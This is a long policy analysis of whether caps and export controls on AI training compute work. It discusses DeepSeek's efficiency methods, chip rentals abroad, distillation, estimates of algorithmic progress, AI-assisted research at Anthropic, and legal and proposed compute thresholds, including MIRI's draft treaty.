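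Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compare DeepSeek's V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that performed about as well or worse. Meta used 30.84 million H100 chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3. The researchers note that the comparison has several confounding factors and that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

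Most of the saving seems to come from V3's sparse design. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts. A router sends each token to eight of them, and one further expert handles every token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama, which uses all of its parameters for every token. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so sparsity alone could account for a nearly 10-fold saving, out of 11-fold in total.

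DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory they occupy and in theory doubles the speed. The shorter numbers cause larger rounding errors, so the engineers scaled them in small groups and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

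The slow links were a particular problem for a sparse model, because its experts sit on different chips and every token has to travel to them and back. DeepSeek's engineers estimated that communication would take about as long as computation. They reduced the delay in several steps:

- The chips sit in servers of eight, and data moves about four times faster within a server than between servers. V3's router chooses experts on no more than four servers for each token. The token crosses the slow network once per server, and the server then passes it along its faster internal links. A token whose eight experts were on eight different servers would need twice as many slow trips.
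- Scheduling software called DualPipe lets a chip compute on one batch of data while another batch is in transit.
- Each server has eight fast network cards, which partly compensate for the slower internal links.
- DeepSeek avoided splitting individual calculations across several chips, a common technique that needs very fast links.

These measures used up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing units for communication during training, which left fewer for the model itself. In the comparison with Llama, sparsity explains all but a factor of about 1.1 of the difference, although 8-bit arithmetic could have contributed a factor of up to 2. Communication probably used up much of that gain.

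### Which methods the controls caused

Much of this would probably have happened without export controls. Researchers had published large sparse language models by 2021, and the V3 report cites work on low-precision training from as early as 2017. Nvidia built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 for all its customers. If anything, the limit on interconnect speed made sparse models less attractive, since they need more communication than ordinary ones. The four-server rule would also make sense on unrestricted H100s, because the gap in speed between the links inside a server and the network between servers is even wider.

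The extra effort on communication is easier to attribute to the controls. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek explain that they used the network cards to make up for the H800's reduced links, and avoided splitting calculations because those links were slow. Their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but they deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". A developer with so few chips has a strong reason to save compute, so the controls may have made DeepSeek adopt known methods sooner and work harder on them.

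Better methods are an imperfect substitute for more chips when rivals can use the same methods. DeepSeek published its designs and much of its software, and American developers can apply them to far more chips. Sanderson and colleagues classify sparse models as an advance that gives the largest gains to developers with a lot of compute. A fisher who invents a better net has the same problem once the owners of bigger boats copy it.

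### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies also responded by moving their computing abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. The October 2023 rule restricted exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries but did not clearly cover renting. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. CSET had identified this gap when the 2023 rule came out.

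BIS took three years to close the remote-access loophole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

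The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one. It covers chips that are already abroad if their owner starts using them for Chinese customers above the threshold. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS added licence requirements for chips going to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, with an exception for American companies. BIS also claims that the earlier rules prohibited some of these rentals, but Morrison Foerster considers that claim contestable.

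The threshold limits how many chips Chinese customers can rent at one site, but not how much computing they can do over time. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s add up to about 32 million units, so a data centre would need a licence to rent out the same cluster. But 750 similar chips could supply V3's 2.788 million chip-hours in about five months instead of two, if the software ran as efficiently on the smaller cluster. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, so somebody will have to judge what a cluster is for.

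Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. He had an interest in opposing the rule, but his remark suggests rented chips mattered to Chinese developers. Smuggling has added an unknown number of chips to China's supply. US officials have claimed that some Chinese companies trained models on banned chips, and a recent study claims to have found signs of this in the models themselves. If these claims are right, estimates of Chinese compute based on legal sales are too low.

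### Licensed chips that China did not want

While BIS was preparing to restrict rentals, the US government was relaxing the limits on sales. President Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more capable successor to the H100, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions that BIS added in January. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which were also subject to a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. Sales to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought. This cap is a quota on an input, and it rises when American companies buy more chips.

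Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found in July that deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August, to Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

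Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. By then about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not yet let them in, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, said in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped sending them.

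The number of chips that reached China in 2026 is a poor measure of how strict the American limit was, because Beijing was also restricting imports to make companies buy Chinese chips. Developers can already run some models on Chinese chips, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) examines how well DeepSeek's models suit a system from the Chinese company Huawei. The United States still banned sales of Nvidia's two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, so Chinese companies could not legally import the best chips whatever Beijing decided.

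### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, saves compute in a different way. The first model's developer uses a lot of compute to find good answers, and the second model only has to imitate them. DeepSeek's R1 paper gives indirect evidence of the saving. Its researchers trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba by large-scale trial and error, which raised its score on a hard mathematics competition to 47 per cent. Another copy, trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help, scored 72.6 per cent. The researchers concluded that distillation took less compute and worked better for small models, but that going beyond the current frontier might still need stronger base models and more training by trial and error.

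DeepSeek was copying its own model in that experiment, and it had also used an R1 model to improve V3's reasoning. American developers say Chinese companies have copied their models as well. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting its models' answers on a large scale, in breach of its terms. DeepSeek has said V3's training data included web pages containing text from OpenAI's models, but that it did not add this text on purpose.

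Distillation works best when another developer has a stronger model to learn from. Export controls leave American developers free to build one, and Chinese developers can then learn from it at a fraction of the cost. This suggests that a compute cap on every developer would be less vulnerable to distillation, because nobody could legally use more compute to train a stronger model.

### A lag of several months

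In January 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 8 months behind closed ones. The two estimates measure different gaps, though they overlap because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Both predate the leading models of late 2026.

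The controls were supposed to keep China from training frontier models, and Chinese developers have reached each new level within about a year. This short lag does not prove that the controls have failed, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Chinese developers might have caught up with the Americans or overtaken them. The same problem arose in judging the licence limit on British Columbia's salmon fleet, where capital kept growing under the limit but more slowly than before.

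Chinese developers say chips are their main constraint. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive, who said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This fits with the size of DeepSeek's cluster and with Lau's reaction to the rental rule. But companies that want more chips have a reason to exaggerate, and none of these statements shows how much faster they would have moved with better supplies. Beijing's refusal of the H200s also suggests that the Chinese government thought its developers could manage without them, or that it would accept slower progress to support a domestic chip industry.

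The two readings are compatible if Chinese developers are short of compute but can make up for much of the shortage. Suppose that the compute in the largest American training runs grows fourfold every year, and that a Chinese developer can use only a tenth as much. On compute alone, it would be about 20 months behind. If its models are seven months behind, then better methods, rented chips and distillation have made up the other 13 months. These invented numbers show how a limit can greatly restrict an input but have only a modest effect on the output. They don't cover effects that a comparison of the best models would miss, such as how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run.

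The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers and raised their costs, but nobody has measured well by how much. The rental rule may provide better evidence, because it restricts a large source of compute from a known date. If rented chips were as important as Lau suggested, the gap should widen over the next year or two, unless BIS grants many licences or Chinese chipmakers make up the shortfall.

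## Experiments on replacing compute with better algorithms

Dupont asked how well salmon fishers could use other inputs to make up for a smaller boat. The equivalent question for AI is how far better algorithms, or more researchers, can make up for less compute. DeepSeek's results can't answer it, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with more chips. Several groups have tried to measure this more directly, either by using records of past models and AI companies or by running small training experiments.

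### How fast the need for compute falls

The usual measure of progress in algorithms is the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

Both methods have to reach the same performance. If a new design needs 10²² FLOP to match a result that used to take 4 × 10²², the gain is 4.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the need for compute. They compared how accurately 230 language models predicted text, given each model's size and the amount of data it learned from. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a fall of almost threefold a year and about 22,000-fold overall. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000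 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). By comparison, catchability in fisheries takes about 22 years to double at the rate Eigaard and colleagues estimated.

The true rate could be well above or below 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the estimate is biased upwards. Developers with more compute also tend to use better methods, so some of the gains attributed to better methods may have come from compute. Correcting for this might shrink the total gain from methods about tenfold and lower the yearly rate to roughly 2.2.

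These estimates concern how well a model predicts text. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other researchers instead compared models by an overall measure of capability. They looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute, and found that the compute needed had fallen by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They had few examples and called the method quite unreliable. Short intervals can produce absurd results. If a model matches one released a month earlier with a fifth of the compute, the annual factor is 5¹², or about 244 million.

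A rate of 10 probably overstates progress under a cap. It describes how quickly latecomers can match something that already exists, and if every developer were capped, nobody would be far ahead to copy from. Ho and colleagues also estimated how much capability rises each year at a fixed compute budget, which is closer to what a cap would allow, but those estimates vary sixteenfold.

### Gains that appear only at scale

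A single yearly rate implies that a better method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on a small modern language model by replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. All the changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older type of network, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. With other researchers' estimates for sparse models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens included, the total gain is still less than 100, far short of 22,000.

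The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes to look for the missing gains. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and most current language models use it. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loose accuracy target, but 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extending the trend to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gives early transformers a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of data adds another factor of 3.7, and it also matters more in large runs. The improvements that help equally at every size add a factor of only 2.6.

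These factors multiply to about 3,360. Because they multiply, the researchers compare their contributions by taking logarithms:

share that depends on scale = log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 88 per cent

The transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent of the gains. Ho and colleagues had credited it with only about 20 per cent, based on a sevenfold advantage, but they warned that this could be too low if transformers also made it easier to use more compute, which seems to have happened.

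If most of the gain from better methods appears only in large training runs, part of what looks like yearly progress in algorithms comes from growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of sparse transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but it stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. A cap that stopped compute from growing would stop this kind of progress too, and the researchers conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

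The evidence for that conclusion is weak for large models. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure comes from extending a trend line far beyond that size. The line's slope depends on how well the LSTMs performed, and few researchers have worked out how to train large LSTMs well. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's, which could reflect better data or many small innovations that nobody tested. The study leaves out methods developed after 2023, including most of the work on training models to reason at length. By another estimate, switching to reasoning models is equivalent to using 10 times more pre-training compute, but these models cost much more to run, so developers save training compute partly by using more inference compute.

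Sanderson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They call an advance compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only with more compute, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for sparse models, and classed both as compute-dependent. They could estimate a saving in operations for only two compute-independent advances: layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position in a text. Each had a gain of only about 1.7.

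They then trained two small models for 50,000 steps each and added one method at a time. A gain below 1 means that the method needed more compute than the standard model:

| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
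| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

(The first two methods economise on attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. FlashAttention speeds up that step by moving less data around the chip.)

The experiments show that some methods help even very small models. They give less support for dividing methods into two classes, because the supposedly compute-independent gains shrank when the model doubled in size. The figures for the first two methods in the larger model also look wrong. Both methods ended with a lower error than the standard model, so by the study's own definition their gains should be at least 1. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware can't stop all progress, while Gundlach and colleagues conclude that such limits could slow it a great deal. Both could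 be right if the limits stop large improvements but not small ones.

### What it takes to invent a method

A cap could also slow progress by making new methods harder to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the total compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced 36 innovations. All 36 went into Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors, and all concern pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The paper also estimates the speed of the hardware, because some methods need little computing in total but many chips at once. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Those for ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware almost 600 times as fast.

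Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This result was inconvenient for Barnett, who thinks some loss of speed is probably worth accepting for the sake of safety.

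His figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether a method still helps in large models, so these discoveries took more compute than the figures show. But researchers who were short of compute would also run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that need little compute. The list can't include discoveries that companies such as OpenAI have kept secret, and it excludes everything that happens after pre-training.

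New methods also take increasing amounts of compute to develop. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, the total compute used to develop each one has grown about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the typical innovation of 2028 to take about 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow progress, and would be 10 to 100 times below the compute used to train the largest models of 2025.

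Barnett's count treats every innovation as equally important, which matters more than any of these gaps. The transformer is one item on his list, and so is RMSNorm, a small refinement of layer normalisation. Under either of his caps, researchers could still have invented the transformer, but they could not have trained models large enough to get most of the benefit, and they might not have recognised its value. Sparse attention made Sanderson's smaller model worse, so a researcher who could train only models of that size would have had good reason to drop it. A strict cap therefore seems likely to preserve most of the gain from small improvements but prevent much of the gain from large ones. This suggests that a compute cap has an advantage over a limit on fishing days, which did not make sonar less useful.

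### Researchers in place of compute

A developer that is short of compute could also hire more researchers, who can partly replace experiments by choosing them more carefully or by designing small tests that predict results in large models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research compute, which makes it the closest AI equivalent to Dupont's study. Its data consist of 27 observations, each describing one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

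They began with the standard method, which looks at how companies respond to prices:

log(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + elasticity × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes. In the equally weighted example used earlier for fishing, a company that lost half its research compute could restore its research effort with about 1.6 times as much labour.

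But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need bigger experiments as the leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces the amount of research compute with the number of experiments it could pay for at close to full scale:

near-frontier experiments = constant × research compute ÷ training compute

The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

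The same facts can suggest that labour and compute are substitutes or complements, depending on whether compute is priced by the unit or by the full-scale experiment. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies moved a growing share of their research spending from staff to compute. Buyers who spend a larger share on something after it becomes cheaper are using it in place of other things, so labour and compute look like substitutes. But the leading models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. If companies spent a larger share on experiments even as their price rose, they evidently couldn't do without them, which makes labour and experiments look like complements.

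Neither estimate is very reliable. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which leaves little variation for wages and prices to explain.

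The first estimate is also fragile. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. An elasticity below 1 would make labour and compute complements in both versions. Dupont's objection to price-based estimates seems to apply here too, since these companies were free to buy more compute.

### AI researchers also need compute

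A company whose AI systems can do research could add researchers without hiring anybody, but it would need chips to run them on. Whitfill and Wu write the total supply of research labour as:

research labour = human researchers + (algorithmic efficiency × inference compute ÷ compute per AI researcher)

Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough inference compute for 900 AI researchers of equal ability. A cap on the size of training runs leaves all 1,000 at work, and the company can buy more chips to run more AI researchers. If a cap on all compute halves the company's chips, it leaves 550 researchers, who also have half as much compute for their experiments. A limit on total compute therefore restricts research on better algorithms as well as the compute those algorithms would replace. In fishing, by contrast, fixing the number of boats did not make engines or sonar less effective.

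Better algorithms would loosen the restriction, because doubling their efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Those researchers could then improve the algorithms further. Whitfill and Wu asked whether this loop could accelerate without limit while the amount of compute stayed fixed, which is the situation that a cap on total compute would create. In their model:

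yearly improvement in algorithms = constant × (current efficiency)^φ × (research effort)^λ

Here φ describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find as efficiency rises, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If the elasticity between labour and compute is above 1, AI researchers can replace experiments, and progress accelerates without limit whenever φ + λ is greater than 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed amount of compute for experiments limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress then accelerates without limit only if φ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

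*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the loop could also slow if there is too little training compute, or too few people for the parts of research that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can take over from human researchers but leaves out limits on experiments and training, so its results can't show what a compute cap would do.

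The best evidence on how much AI already contributes comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, takes no payment for this work. Its staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress had sped up 1.9-fold, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

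METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to the use of AI in research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident the cause was not faster growth in training compute. Anthropic did not necessarily manage with less compute, since its training compute could have kept growing at its old pace and the AI assistants also ran on chips. The finding shows what AI labour can add at a company with plenty of compute, but nobody has measured what it could do for a company that had just lost half its chips.

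Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the company as much. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding tools had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

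If individual researchers are many times more productive but the company moves only twice as fast, something else must be holding it back. Compute for experiments is an obvious candidate, which would fit Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. But the employees may have overestimated their own speed. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would be a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion.

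Outsiders can check very little of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it was.

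On 30 November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. In the same announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The rule restricts AI labour, a substitute for compute, without restricting chips. It covers only the newest model, so Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous one while they wait.

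## Legal compute thresholds and proposed compute caps

Anthropic's waiting period is voluntary. Laws on training compute set thresholds but don't ban training above them. Pistillo and colleagues trace the first threshold to an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked when he returned to office. The European Union, California and New York have since adopted their own thresholds. Several groups of researchers want to go further and cap compute. Their proposals differ mainly in what a developer could still use in place of more compute.

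### Thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much compute. The Commission can also impose the same duties on the developer of a model below the threshold.

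California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Whether a model exceeds these thresholds depends on what compute regulators count. Pistillo and colleagues note that most estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run. The EU counts everything that improves a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California's count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to improve by reinforcement learning is therefore below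 10²⁶ FLOP by the usual estimate but above it by California's count.

Even under the EU's broad method of counting compute, distillation adds very little to a model's total. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1's reasoning into smaller models. If each example was 10,000 tokens long, generating them took roughly 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. The compute used to train R1 itself doesn't count toward the smaller models' totals.

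### Inference in place of training

Training compute has also become a weaker guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. According to Epoch, OpenAI gained more per dollar from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from pre-training a larger one. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

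Epoch expected training compute to rise again, and it seems to have risen. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s and ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, five months of training would use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. So the thresholds still cover the largest models, but ranking models by training compute can put a weaker model above a stronger one.

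A developer can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason for longer, which uses more inference compute. None of the three laws counts the inference compute a model uses to answer customers. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws on frontier AI were based on the assumption that progress would come from larger pre-training runs, at a time when companies were turning to reasoning.

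A developer trains a model once but runs inference for every answer, so replacing training compute with inference compute reduces the total only until the model has given a certain number of answers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that a typical answer from a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and that OpenAI handles 2.5 billion prompts a day. In an invented example, a developer cuts a training run from 3 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to stay below California's threshold, and compensates by having the model write ten times as much for each answer. This saves 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in training but uses an extra 7.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, so the saving is used up after about 29 billion answers, or less than 12 days at 2.5 billion answers a day. A laboratory that used the model only for its own research, at 10 million answers a day, would take eight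 years to use up the saving.

Inference is therefore an expensive substitute when a company has many customers, and a cheap one when a company keeps its best model to itself. Many proposed caps are meant to prevent the second kind of company from using AI to build better AI.

Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, object to all these laws because a small model in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a large one used carefully. They would regulate by use and training data instead. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on compute for every kind of harm, but it is weaker against a rule aimed only at the most capable models, which still take an enormous amount of compute to train.

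### A cap on compute, chips and research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task, until they can do it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for this purpose, which the United States and China would lead and which might last for decades. Its limits on training are:

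| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft counts either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not get a larger allowance by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

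The draft also limits chips, because inspectors can't count the operations on chips they don't know about. Any linked group of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. An unmonitored group would be too slow for a banned run. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, and real training runs are slower.

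A limit on speed alone would miss chips like Nvidia's H20, which is slow at arithmetic but good at running models. An H20 has about 0.15 times the speed of an H100, so a company could own more than 100 before reaching the limit. The draft therefore also limits a group's total memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. An H20 has 96 gigabytes, so 14 of them would exceed the memory limit.

Better algorithms would undo both limits. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues conclude that regulators would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider both impractical and wrong. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer alone saved as much compute as two ordinary years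 of progress. Another of their worries is a future approach to AI that hardly needs specialised chips.

The draft treaty would also ban the research, at least where it would advance general AI or make the treaty harder to verify. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, had found that even strict compute caps would have allowed about half of the innovations he studied, which helps explain why the treaty doesn't rely on a cap alone. This suggests that the closest fishing parallel is the Dutch herring law that prevented technical change for centuries, rather than any limit on boats or days at sea.

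A ban on research would prevent substitution more completely than any other measure in these proposals, but it would also have the greatest drawbacks. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protection. But an algorithm can be stored on a laptop, and a good idea leaves much less evidence than a data centre. They also concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, though they expect an uncontrolled race to superintelligence to concentrate power even more.

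The draft lets people run existing models as much as they like and improve the results without changing a model's parameters, for example with better prompts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats limits on training, on later modification and on inference as separate tools, and notes that limits on training matter less once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues accept this, and wrote in 2025 that if AI could substantially automate AI research, regulators would have to control inference as well. METR's estimate that Anthropic is now moving about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, suggests that AI is close to that point or has already reached it.

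### Lowering the cap

A treaty could instead allow research and keep tightening the limit. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agency that could lower the cap on computation to compensate for better algorithms. Australia's prawn managers similarly tightened limits on nets to compensate for better fishing technology. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the threshold for MIRI's ban would have to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. The ban would then apply to small training runs that the draft now exempts even from monitoring.

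A forum post announcing a paper on enforcement, *Is a pause enforceable?*, asks whether every such policy has a breakdown point, where training runs become too small to police. The arithmetic suggests that every policy does, unless something also slows the research. A policy could also fail sooner for political reasons. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days, after which either the United States or China could veto the change.

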